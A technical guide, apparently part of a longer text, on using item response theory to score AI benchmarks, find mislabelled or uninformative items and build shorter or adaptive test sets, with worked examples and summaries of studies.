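| Item | a | b | Answer | P if θ = 1 | P if θ = 2 | P if θ = 1.86 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1 | Right | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | Right | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
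| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Right | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2 | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Weighted total | | | 4.0 | 3.13 | 4.11 | 4.00 |

The model's actual weighted total is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.0. Its estimated ability is the value at which the expected weighted total, the sum of each P times its a, is also 4.0. An ability of 1 gives 3.13, which is too low, and 2 gives 4.11, which is slightly too high. Trying values in between leads to 1.86.

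The information from the four items at that point totals 0.80, so the standard error is 1.12. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 4.1, or from slightly below average to far above it. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the item values as exact when they are also estimates.

If the model had passed all four items, this method would give no finite estimate, because raising θ would always make four right answers more likely. Analysts usually solve this with a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible before seeing the answers. With the usual prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, four right answers give an estimate of 1.41. For the original answers, the prior roughly halves the estimate, from 1.86 to 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.67. This effect shrinks as the model answers more items. Hofmann and colleagues score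 new models this way, with fixed item values and a prior on ability.

### Estimation methods

Fitting a whole matrix is harder because the abilities and the item values are all unknown. The classical solution, *marginal maximum likelihood*, assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates the item values by averaging over every ability a model might have. *CalibratedRubric* does the averaging on a grid of 41 abilities between −4 and 4, with priors on the item values. Programs typically use the current item values to work out how likely each grid point is for each model, refit the items using those probabilities, and repeat until the item values barely change. They then estimate the abilities.

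This approach has long been used in human testing but can fail on benchmark data. Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a widely used R package, on six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks with 2,211 models each. It failed to converge on four of them, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Items that nearly every model passes or fails, or pairs of items with almost identical answers, can cause this. A different problem is that an item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite if the item perfectly separates strong models from weak ones. The prior in *CalibratedRubric* puts most of its weight on discriminations between about 0.4 and 2.7, which prevents one such item from dominating the scores.

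*Markov chain Monte Carlo* randomly draws thousands of sets of values for all the unknowns, drawing each set roughly in proportion to how plausible it is given the data and priors. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. Hofmann and colleagues used this method to fit a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, with answers from 102 models. Its drawback is computing time, which grows with the number of items.

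*Variational inference* is much faster because it fits a simpler distribution to approximate the full range of plausible values. The Python package py-irt uses it. Dhar and colleagues compared py-irt with a method that finds only the single most plausible set of values. For the 1PL, the two methods put the items in nearly the same order of difficulty, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. For discrimination in the 2PL, the correlation was 0.13, and under the 3PL even the difficulties were unrelated. Py-irt had pushed the 2PL discriminations towards zero, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to its prior.

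That comparison alone can't show which method was wrong. Qu and colleagues tested py-irt on simulated data with known true values and found it substantially less accurate than the alternatives, especially for discrimination. They left every setting except the limit on training rounds at its default, so other settings might make it more accurate. An analyst who has used py-irt to fit a 2PL should still refit at least part of the data with another tool before interpreting the discriminations.

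*Neural estimators* train a network to produce the abilities and item values. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with one branch for models and another for items, and combines their outputs with an IRT formula. The paper applies this method to audit 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. The network makes large matrices manageable, but it still has only as many answers per item as there are models.

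Qu and colleagues' own method uses *majorization–minimization*. The function that measures misfit is hard to minimise directly, so at each step the method replaces it with a simple bowl-shaped curve that touches it at the current estimate and lies above it everywhere else. Moving to a lower point on this curve can never make the real fit worse. On the six leaderboard benchmarks, the method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, and in simulations it was about as accurate or better. It doesn't yet provide error bounds, so an analyst would need to resample the data to estimate the uncertainty.

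Some evaluation records give the probability that a model assigned to the right option, which is more informative than a 1 or a 0. Takayama and Shimizu's *fractional-response* method puts these probabilities in the response matrix alongside right-or-wrong answers and fits a single 2PL to both, so models with only right-or-wrong records can stay in the analysis. In simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding models with right-or-wrong answers. When the sample of probabilities was already precise, adding noisier right-or-wrong answers with equal weight sometimes made the estimates worse.

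Those simulations assumed that the two kinds of data have the same expected value, but in real data they may not. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from HELM, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two test setups. A reasoning model's probability of reaching the right answer after long thought can also be very different from its probability of giving that answer immediately.

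### How many models are enough

Jiang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these tools. They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, so they knew the true values. They then tested marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a two-branch neural estimator across 18,000 conditions. They checked whether each tool could complete the estimation and how reliable its model rankings, performance predictions and item estimates were.

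The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could handle the size, but they could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. AI benchmarks often combine these conditions, so a fit that finishes quickly and without errors is weak evidence that its results are right.

Adding items does not make up for having too few models. In Qu and colleagues' simulations, more items made the ability estimates more accurate but barely improved the item estimates; improving those took more models. Takayama and Shimizu add that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't provide another independent test taker.

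Dhar and colleagues tested the stability of item estimates by splitting 102 models at random into two halves of 51 and fitting each half separately. On MGSM, the rank correlation between the halves averaged 0.61 for discrimination under the 2PL, with a range of 0.42 to 0.75, and 0.71 for guessing floors under the 3PL. They call this strong agreement, which seems generous. A standard formula for doubling the sample suggests that discrimination estimates from two separate sets of 102 models would correlate at about 0.76. That might be enough to say which items generally discriminate well, but not to single out one item as the worst.

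Splitting the models at random probably also overstates the agreement between halves, since models from the same family end up in both. Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination, and with complete data, ranking models by 1PL ability is as reliable as ranking them by total score. With a few dozen models, an analyst can reasonably report a 1PL and not estimate separate discriminations for each item.

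To check whether a particular matrix is big enough, the analyst can repeat Jiang and colleagues' exercise on a small scale. The analyst generates artificial matrices from the fitted values, with the same number of models, the same clusters and the same empty cells, then refits them and checks how closely the new estimates match the fitted values. If the program can't recover the discriminations from data that follow the 2PL exactly, its estimates from the real data are not worth interpreting.

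### Held-out prediction

The most basic check is to predict answers that were left out of the fit. An analyst hides perhaps a tenth of the cells, fits the formula to the rest and compares the predicted probabilities with the hidden answers. The usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer that occurred. A predicted 90% chance that a model gets an item right gives a log loss of 0.11 if it does and 2.3 if it doesn't, so log loss penalises confident errors heavily.

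Dhar and colleagues' figures show what typical values look like, although they measured them on the same data they used for fitting. On MGSM, the average loss fell from 0.426 with the 1PL to 0.389 with the 2PL, which means the typical probability given to the actual answer rose from 65% to 68%. The 3PL made no further difference. On Global MMLU, the typical probability rose from 84% with the 1PL to 88% with the 2PL. The 2PL fitted better on all 53 matrices, as expected, because the 1PL is a special case of the 2PL.

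Single cells are fairly easy to predict if a near-copy of the same model is still in the matrix, so hiding whole model families is a better test of how well the item values will work for a new model. The analyst estimates the item values without the hidden family, uses half of each hidden model's answers to estimate its ability, and predicts the other half.

The formula that best fits the calibration set may not be the best one for the intended use, as Dhar and colleagues found when they held out a fifth of the models. They chose the most informative half of the items under each formula and compared the held-out models' accuracy on that half with their accuracy on all the items. On Global MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 for the 1PL, 0.83 for the 2PL and 0.69 for the 3PL. The comparison somewhat favours the 1PL, because the target was plain accuracy, which counts every item equally.

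### Item fit

A formula can predict well on average and still be badly wrong about particular items. To find these, an analyst can sort the models into groups by ability and compare the share in each group that passed the item with the share the formula predicts. A common summary for the 1PL is infit:

infit = Σ(y − P)² / ΣP(1 − P)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both sums run over the models. The numerator is the sum of the squared prediction errors and the denominator is the sum expected from chance alone, so infit should be close to 1.

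Suppose five models have predicted chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 of passing an item. If the three strongest pass and the other two fail, infit is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.5, because the results are closer to the predictions than chance would usually make them. If instead the strongest fails and the weakest passes, with the other results unchanged, infit is 1.95/0.75, or 2.6. Across many models, a value that high would suggest a wrong answer key or an item that measures something else. Low values often just mean that the item discriminates more sharply than the 1PL allows.

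Fixed cut-offs need some care. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), which applies a Rasch-type model to survey answers, set its cut-off at 1.30 in advance. But in data simulated to follow the fitted model exactly, the average infit was 0.88 instead of the expected 1, so an item with an infit of 1.2 would be more unusual than it looks. Simulating matrices of the same size as the real one gives a better idea of which infit values are normal.

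Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a tester can ask an AI model the same item many times in separate sessions and so estimate P directly. This is nearly impossible with people, who remember questions they have already seen. The estimates provide another check on the fit. Suppose model X passes one item in 80 of 100 attempts and model Y in 60, while on another item X passes 30 times and Y 50. Each difference is about three standard errors. With a single ability and positive discriminations, X can't be better on one item and worse on the other, so either one of the items is faulty or the two models have different strengths. If many items show such reversals, one ability isn't enough.

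### Local dependence

All these formulas assume that once we know a model's ability, knowing its answer to one item doesn't help us predict its answer to another. Questions about the same passage can break this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. Items that share a prompt template can also break it, and analysts have found this kind of dependence on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

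Local dependence makes results look more precise than they are. If a benchmark of 100 items consists of 50 pairs of near-duplicates, adding up the item information counts everything twice, and the true standard error is about 1.4 times the reported one. An item with many near-duplicates may also get a high discrimination estimate, because the estimated ability partly reflects whatever the duplicates share.

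The standard check, Yen's Q3, subtracts the predicted chance of a correct answer from each score and correlates the remainders for every pair of items. These correlations should be close to zero. The MMLU-Pro matrix has about 75 million pairs but only 48 models, so nearly three million pairs would have correlations beyond 0.3 in either direction by chance. It makes more sense to average the correlations within groups of items that might share something, such as a passage, source or template, and compare that average with the one between groups. *CalibratedRubric* leaves Q3 for future work and instead checks whether a few patterns account for much of the leftover variation.

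### Dropping model families

Rows can depend on each other too. If half the models in a calibration set derive from one base model, an item that happens to suit that base model will look easy. To test for this, an analyst removes one model family at a time, refits everything and checks how the remaining results change. Each refit resets the scale's origin and unit, so the analyst must put the fits on a common scale before comparing them, for example by giving the item difficulties the same mean and standard deviation in each fit.

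Reporting the largest changes as well as the average correlation is useful because a few items can change a lot in a fit that looks stable overall. The concern has some empirical support, since Takayama and Shimizu found different response patterns for different model families on MMLU. Hofmann and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving the six models they planned to test, and those models' relatives, out of the calibration set.

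Changing the test conditions can also show how far the item values carry over. On MGSM, Dhar and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty under the 2PL and only 0.10 for discrimination. Discrimination estimates from random halves of the models within a language agreed much better than that, so noise probably doesn't fully explain why agreement across languages was so low. Of the MGSM items they tested, 48% were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. An analyst can't assume that item properties estimated in one language hold for a translation, and the same caution applies to a new prompt or scaffold.

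### Comparison with plain averages

An analyst should always compare the ability ranking with a ranking by plain accuracy. If the two are nearly the same, plain accuracy is usually enough, unless the response matrix has missing entries. Qu and colleagues compared the two rankings on seven benchmarks and found that they differed more on benchmarks whose items varied more in discrimination. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for instance, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B ranked substantially higher by ability than by accuracy. Qu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may underestimate these models.

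That may be so, but the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is right. Vidal gave a more striking example in a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair. Claude Opus 4.1 got 245 of 337 questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 247, yet their estimated abilities were almost one standard deviation apart. If both models answered the same questions, the 1PL would put them almost level, so the gap must come from weighting some questions much more heavily than others. It could reflect a real difference on the most informative questions, or a handful of badly estimated discriminations. Rescoring both models without the most heavily weighted questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

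The best evidence for IRT scores comes from using them to predict results outside the benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues used models' scores on one benchmark to predict their ranks on another that tests a similar ability. One such pair was MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They attribute much of their improvement over existing methods to using estimated ability instead of accuracy. However, they tested partly trained checkpoints of open models, and finished commercial systems may behave differently.

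Other comparisons show no benefit from IRT. Dhar and colleagues chose items by their average accuracy, without IRT, and used them to rank held-out models in other languages. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.954 on MGSM and 0.879 on Global MMLU, compared with 0.949 and 0.877 when they chose items with the 1PL.

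## Finding wrong answer keys and uninformative questions

The response matrix used for IRT can expose faulty items even where IRT ranks models no better than plain accuracy does. On a sound item, stronger models succeed more often than weaker ones. If the answer key is wrong, a model that finds the true answer loses the point, so stronger models are marked right less often.

If a four-option question has a wrong key, models that guess will match the key about 25% of the time, while models that know the answer will almost never match it. A program that allows negative discriminations will estimate one for this item. Most programs don't allow them, so a 2PL will give the item a discrimination near zero or a very high difficulty, and a noisy or hard item can get the same estimates. The 4PL can show the pattern through its ceiling, d. Setting d to 0 turns the formula into P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))),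 a curve that starts at c for weak models and falls towards zero for strong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues included a ceiling of this kind, which they called feasibility, in their 2021 model of SQuAD, and reported that the model could identify annotation errors.

### Screening with correlations

An analyst can also look for the pattern without fitting an IRT model. Benchmarks usually summarise an AI model by its average score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if this average holds all the information about ability, the data follow the 1PL and no two items should correlate negatively. An item that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is therefore suspicious.

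They ranked the items in each of nine benchmarks by average correlation. Reviewers with relevant expertise, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then checked the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of those items had real flaws. Many flaws were in the marking. For example, HELM's marking program for GSM8K rejected "$7.00" when the answer key was 7. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault, and in 93% of those the fault was in the marking.

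*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares many statistics for finding bad items, using benchmarks where the bad items are known. Each statistic's score is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. On three AI benchmarks, an item's average correlation with the other items scored 0.87 to 0.89, and 2PL discrimination scored 0.71 to 0.87. The paper's own statistic, which measures how well an increasing function of one item's results predicts another's, scored 0.86 to 0.91. Fitting a 2PL therefore seems to add little for a first screen.

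### Forcing the ceiling to 0 and to 1

Land and Bikel ran their 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three contain factual questions: GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K. In the other four, the model picks the best of several AI responses. Developers use these four to test AI judges and reward models, which score responses so that other models can learn from the scores.

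The researchers dropped 137 items whose most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the generative models gave the same answer. They fitted the remaining 19,164 in two stages. In the first, they estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items whose results correlated above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. Leaving out the others kept most mislabelled items from distorting the ability scale. In the second, they held the abilities fixed, brought back the items left out of the first stage, and fitted each item separately to estimate all four of its values.

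The fitted ceilings were little use for ranking suspect items, because nearly two-thirds were above 0.999. The program could also settle on a poor solution, and it gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore refitted every item twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compared the average log-likelihood per model.

In an invented example, three of five equally weak models match the key on a two-option item, and none of five equally strong models do. The best-fitting curve that can't fall is a flat line at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.61. A curve that falls from 60% to 0% gives −0.34. The difference is +0.27, and a positive difference means the falling curve fits the answers better.

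The score was positive for 874 items. Leaving aside items with no clear best answer, 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled. Counting how often the ten best models' answers differed from the key gave 91.5%, a difference of seven items. The gap was wider in the top 100, at 98% against 89%. Low discrimination in a plain 2PL matched 95% of the top 100 but only 72.5% of the top 200. Most of the signal therefore comes from the best models' answers differing from the key, and the forced ceilings improve precision further. With 57 models, precision in the top 100 was still 97%, but with seven it fell to 71%, below the simple count's 75%.

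These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which keys were wrong after reading up to three strong models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative. It was also one of the 114 models, though removing it left the ranking of items almost unchanged. A bigger worry is that strong models could share a mistake. They would then reject a correct key, the detector would flag it, and GPT-5.4 might well agree with them. Land and Bikel reviewed the higher-scoring items outside GPQA by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes defended the key when the item had no single best answer.

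They found three recurring sources of bad labels:

- **The construction rule.** RM-Bench sometimes pairs a very short "good" response with a detailed "bad" one containing a planted flaw. In one programming item, the supposedly better response restates the task in a sentence and has no code, while the other has a working program.
- **Inherited errors.** A calculus problem about a hawk dropping its prey has the answer 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro's developers turned it into a multiple-choice question with 198.7 as the key, and JudgeBench copied the mistake.
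- **No single best answer.** In one mathematics item, two of the options differ only by a space.

The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the benchmark on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have learned the benchmark's labels, including the errors, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The responses don't show which explanation is right, and the developers have not released the training data.

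### Item properties across eleven benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues used their neural version of the 4PL to compare whole benchmarks. The table gives the average item values they estimated.

| Benchmark | Subject | Difficulty | Discrimination | Floor | Ceiling |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| TheoremQA | Science | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Knowledge | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
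| MATH | Mathematics | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| MBPP | Programming | −0.35 | 1.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| BBH | General | −0.60 | 1.38 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −0.64 | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| MMLU | General | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| HellaSwag | General | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| ARC Challenge | General | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

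No benchmark did well on every measure. ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and HumanEval were so easy that they could not separate the best models, and GSM8K left those models the least room to improve. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA had the lowest discrimination. Zhou and colleagues interpreted the low ceilings on these two as a sign of flawed questions, and unusually high floors on individual items as a sign of possible contamination.

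The data don't establish either reading. The study used 12 models, so each item's four values are estimated from only 12 answers. The three hardest benchmarks also have the three lowest ceilings, as we would expect if their questions were too hard for even the strongest models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. The average floors of about 0.25 on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU match the chance rate for questions with four options.

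Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their item values could help reproduce human preferences. They ranked models on the 1,000 most informative items and compared the result with a combined ranking from two sites where people vote on answers. Without the weak models, the agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for all the items. Those values are consistent with a ranking of only seven models, where the selected items put 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order as the human ranking and the full set put 13. With the weak models included, agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.69, which is consistent with one more pair in the same order among ten models. The result is encouraging but could easily change with a few more models.

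How informative an item is also depends on which models are being tested. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applied IRT to 29 datasets and 18 models, and found that HellaSwag was among the three best at separating the strongest models of the time, but it is the second easiest in Zhou and colleagues' table. So an item that every current model passes isn't necessarily faulty, and may still be useful for testing weaker models.

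### Correct keys that look wrong

The main danger is mistaking a very hard item for a mislabelled one, because both can produce the same response pattern. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger models are capable enough to be misled by a plausible wrong option. If only one exceptional model among the stronger ones answers correctly, the fitted curve still falls as ability increases. Land and Bikel acknowledge that responses alone can't distinguish this case from a wrong key.

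GPQA Diamond gives some idea of how often it happens. Each question entered the benchmark only after two independent experts had answered it correctly. Land and Bikel treated all its keys as right, yet their method flagged six of the 165 items, or 3.6%. Across all seven benchmarks, it flagged about 1% of the items that GPT-5.4 classified as sound. Either the method raises more false alarms on expert questions or some of the six keys are wrong. One of the six questions asks which genomics pitfalls are "the most common" sources of errors that are hard to spot, which leaves some room for dispute.

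When most models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key isn't necessarily wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions. On 94 of the questions, no model chose the key's answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. An AI auditor and a second AI reviewer instructed to defend the published key both rejected it on 59 of these questions, but not on the other 35 (37%).

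Deleting items because most strong models fail them can also penalise the best model. Suppose it leads the runner-up by two percentage points on a 500-item benchmark because it alone can answer ten of the questions. If an analyst removes those ten as suspicious, the lead disappears. A specialist model faces the same risk when its subject makes up a small part of the benchmark, since items that need a rare skill can correlate negatively with the rest. Hardy and colleagues recommend screening within topics for this reason. Analysts can also repeat the analysis when stronger models arrive. If those models pass an item that earlier ones failed, the key was probably right, unless the answer had leaked.

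Items that every model fails need separate treatment, because a slope can't be estimated when every score is zero. Land and Bikel found 27 such items among those they had dropped, read them all, and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective. All 27 came from preference benchmarks, so the proportion mislabelled may be much lower for difficult science questions.

### Manual re-annotation

Human review of the items gives evidence that doesn't depend on the models' answers. Gema and colleagues (2025) re-annotated MMLU questions to make MMLU-Redux and, as Land and Bikel note, found enough errors to change the models' ranking. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did the same for GSM8K. Truong and colleagues report that this revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. They also report that about 5% of the questions are invalid, but in the labelled data they used, 88 of 997 questions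 (nearly 9%) are labelled invalid.

Automatic screening can miss most of the flaws recorded in these labels. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for flaws using the probabilities that models assign to each option. MMLU-Redux's experts had marked nine of the 373 shared questions as flawed, and the paper's method found two to four of them, depending on the signal used. A program that flagged nothing would have been correct on about 98% of these questions, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for such tools. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviewed 14 research reports and found that tools with high accuracy were often poor at detecting real flaws.

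Re-annotation is also imperfect. Vendrow and colleagues used disagreement between models to find suspicious questions, so their labels aren't fully independent of model answers. Truong and colleagues' reviewer, guided by the correlation method, found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the revision had missed.

The choice of items to check can also bias the corrected scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the marking and only 19 to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and excluded 86 of the part's 202 questions. The model's score rose from 47% to 79%. But if those 86 questions had earned no credit before, dropping them would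 by itself have raised the score to about 82%.

Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory problems, is better evidence. The physicists checked every question, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the same model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

### What the reviewer has to decide

A reviewer should work out the answer before looking at the key or the models' responses. The auditor in *From Small to Large* chose its own answer before judging the key and never saw the models' answers. The reviewer then has to decide whether the question has exactly one defensible answer. A missing assumption is a flaw if the reader needs it and can't infer it. For example, one physics question that Ansari and colleagues repaired originally omitted a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

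If the question and key are sound but the marking is wrong, the reviewer should keep the item and have the responses marked again. The reviewer must also judge whether the item tests what the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, Truong and colleagues describe a safety prompt that used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

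Finally, the reviewer must either repair the item or remove it. Repair keeps the benchmark's coverage, but the models have to be run again if the question's wording changes. If only the key was wrong, the saved responses can be rescored. Either way, the same change must apply to every model, including those that gained from the error, and reviewers should set the rule for removal before anyone sees its effect on the ranking. They should also review a random sample of unflagged items in the same way to estimate how many faults the screen missed. In the medical audit, removing all 125 questions with rejected keys raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the order of the 12 models only by breaking a tie.

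## Shortening a benchmark without changing its results

Even after reviewers have removed a benchmark's faulty items, many of the remaining ones add little information. If nearly every past model either passed both of two items or failed both, a new model's result on the first will usually predict its result on the second, yet running the second takes just as much computation. Testers can find such overlaps in the response matrix and use them to shorten the benchmark, which can save a lot. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one model through HELM takes over 4,000 hours on graphics processors, or costs more than $10,000 for a model that testers pay to use. Developers also want to test the same model many times during training.

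Any more elaborate method of shortening a benchmark has to beat a random sample of items. If a model would get 60% on the full benchmark, its score on 100 random items will be off by about 3.9 percentage points on average. This error is nearly the same whether the benchmark has 2,000 items or 14,000, and halving it requires sampling four times as many items.

Past results can reduce this error because they show how scores on a few items relate to scores on all of them. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 random subsets of various sizes from each of six benchmarks and fitted a curve to predict the full score from the subset score. Even with 200 items or fewer, the typical subset gave an error below three points, so many different subsets predict the full score about equally well.

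### Three procedures

A *fixed subset* gives every new model the same items. One common way to choose them, called anchor points, groups items that past models tended to pass or fail together. The analyst keeps one item from the middle of each group and weights it by the group's size. If 1,000 items fall into groups of 600, 300 and 100, a model that passes the items kept from the first and third groups but fails the one from the second gets an estimated score of 70%. Real short forms use dozens or hundreds of groups.

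The second procedure adds a *model that predicts the full score*, which can be a regression fitted to past models' subset and full scores or an IRT model that fills in the missing answers. Suppose a new model answers 100 of 1,000 items and gets 62 right. The analyst estimates its ability from those answers and calculates its chance of passing each of the other 900. If these chances average 58%, it should get about 522 more right, so its estimated score is 58.4%. Maia Polo and colleagues average this kind of estimate with the weighted subset score, giving the subset score more weight when the subset is large or when the IRT model has predicted poorly.

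An *adaptive test* chooses items separately for each model. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate. School and admissions tests have long worked this way.

### Three steps of an adaptive test

The table gives the information from five invented items at three ability estimates, using the 2PL formula a²P(1 − P). The test starts at θ = 0, the average ability, with the usual normal prior.

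| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.49 | At θ = 1.01 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | **0.56** | used | used |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.34 | **0.49** | used |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.18 | **0.43** |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

1. Item 2 has the most information at θ = 0, so the model gets it first. It answers correctly, which raises the estimate to 0.49 and lowers the standard error from 1 to 0.82.
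2. At 0.49, item 3 is the most informative. The model passes again. The estimate rises to 1.01, with a standard error of 0.73.
3. Item 4 is now the best choice, although the model has only a 12% chance of passing it. It fails, and the estimate falls slightly to 0.91, with a standard error of 0.66.

The last answer changed the estimate very little because the program had already predicted a failure. The model had a 56% chance of passing item 5 at that step, but that item discriminates so weakly that its result would have been even less useful. A real test would have hundreds of items, so the program could usually find one that discriminates strongly and has a difficulty close to the model's ability.

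Testers can stop after a set number of items or once the standard error is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues used the second rule to track a model through its training, stopping when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so no fixed length would have suited every checkpoint.

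### tinyBenchmarks and metabench

Maia Polo and colleagues made fixed subsets of four benchmark collections, including the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM. For the leaderboard, they chose the items using results from three-quarters of 395 models and tested the subsets on the rest. With 100 items per benchmark, compared with roughly 14,000 in the full MMLU, the best methods estimated a model's full score with an average error of about two percentage points. A random sample would need about 380 items to do as well for a model that scores 60%, so the best methods need about a quarter as many items. An error of two points is too large to rank models with similar scores.

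The result held when the researchers used the newest quarter of the models as the test group. They also tested 40 models tuned for particular fields, such as biology or finance. On these models, accuracy fell noticeably for subsets chosen by grouping items by their right-or-wrong patterns, but only slightly for subsets chosen by grouping items by their IRT values.

Kipnis and colleagues doubted the IRT part of this work because it estimated up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 models. They instead estimated one ability per benchmark, using more than 5,000 models. They first removed items that over 95% of models passed and items whose results were almost unrelated to the total score. Next they searched random subsets for a good set of 350 items per benchmark, fitted IRT models to those, and kept items that were informative at different ability levels. This cut 28,632 items to 858, just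 under 3% of the original number.

On models held out for testing, the root mean square error, which penalises large misses more than a plain average does, was 1.24 points per benchmark and 0.58 for the average of all six. The 858 items did better than the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size. However, the test models were a random tenth of the same leaderboard. The full collection held 6,875 models from 1,355 users, and many of the test models were probably closely related to models used to choose the items, which makes their scores easier to predict.

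### Fluid Benchmarking during training

Hofmann and colleagues tested their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models' training runs. Adaptive testing suits training runs because the items suitable for testing a nearly untrained model are far too easy for the finished one.

They compared it with two simpler methods that used the same number of items, chosen at random. One calculated plain accuracy, and the other estimated ability. "Rank error" in the table is how far a model's predicted rank on a related benchmark was from its actual rank. "Jumpiness" is the total up-and-down movement of the training curve divided by its net change from start to finish.

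| Items | Rank error: accuracy | Ability | Adaptive | Jumpiness: accuracy | Ability | Adaptive |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The rank advantage of estimated ability over accuracy nearly disappears at 500 items. The smoother curves come mainly from choosing items adaptively. On this measure, the 100-item tinyBenchmarks forms scored 30.5, worse than the 19.8 for accuracy on randomly chosen items, so a short form that predicts final scores well can still track training poorly.

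The adaptive test also mostly avoided mislabelled items, because they tend to have low discrimination and so give little information. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

Hofmann and colleagues report that 50 adaptive items beat accuracy on the full benchmark on every measure, but the result for jumpiness needs some care. Full-benchmark accuracy scored 23.8 on jumpiness, far worse than accuracy on 500 random items, even though using every item removes sampling error. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change, so a benchmark on which a model hardly improves can produce an enormous value and dominate the average. The measure also gives better scores to curves that move steadily in one direction, which is only right if the model's ability also changes that way.

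### Models stronger than the calibration set

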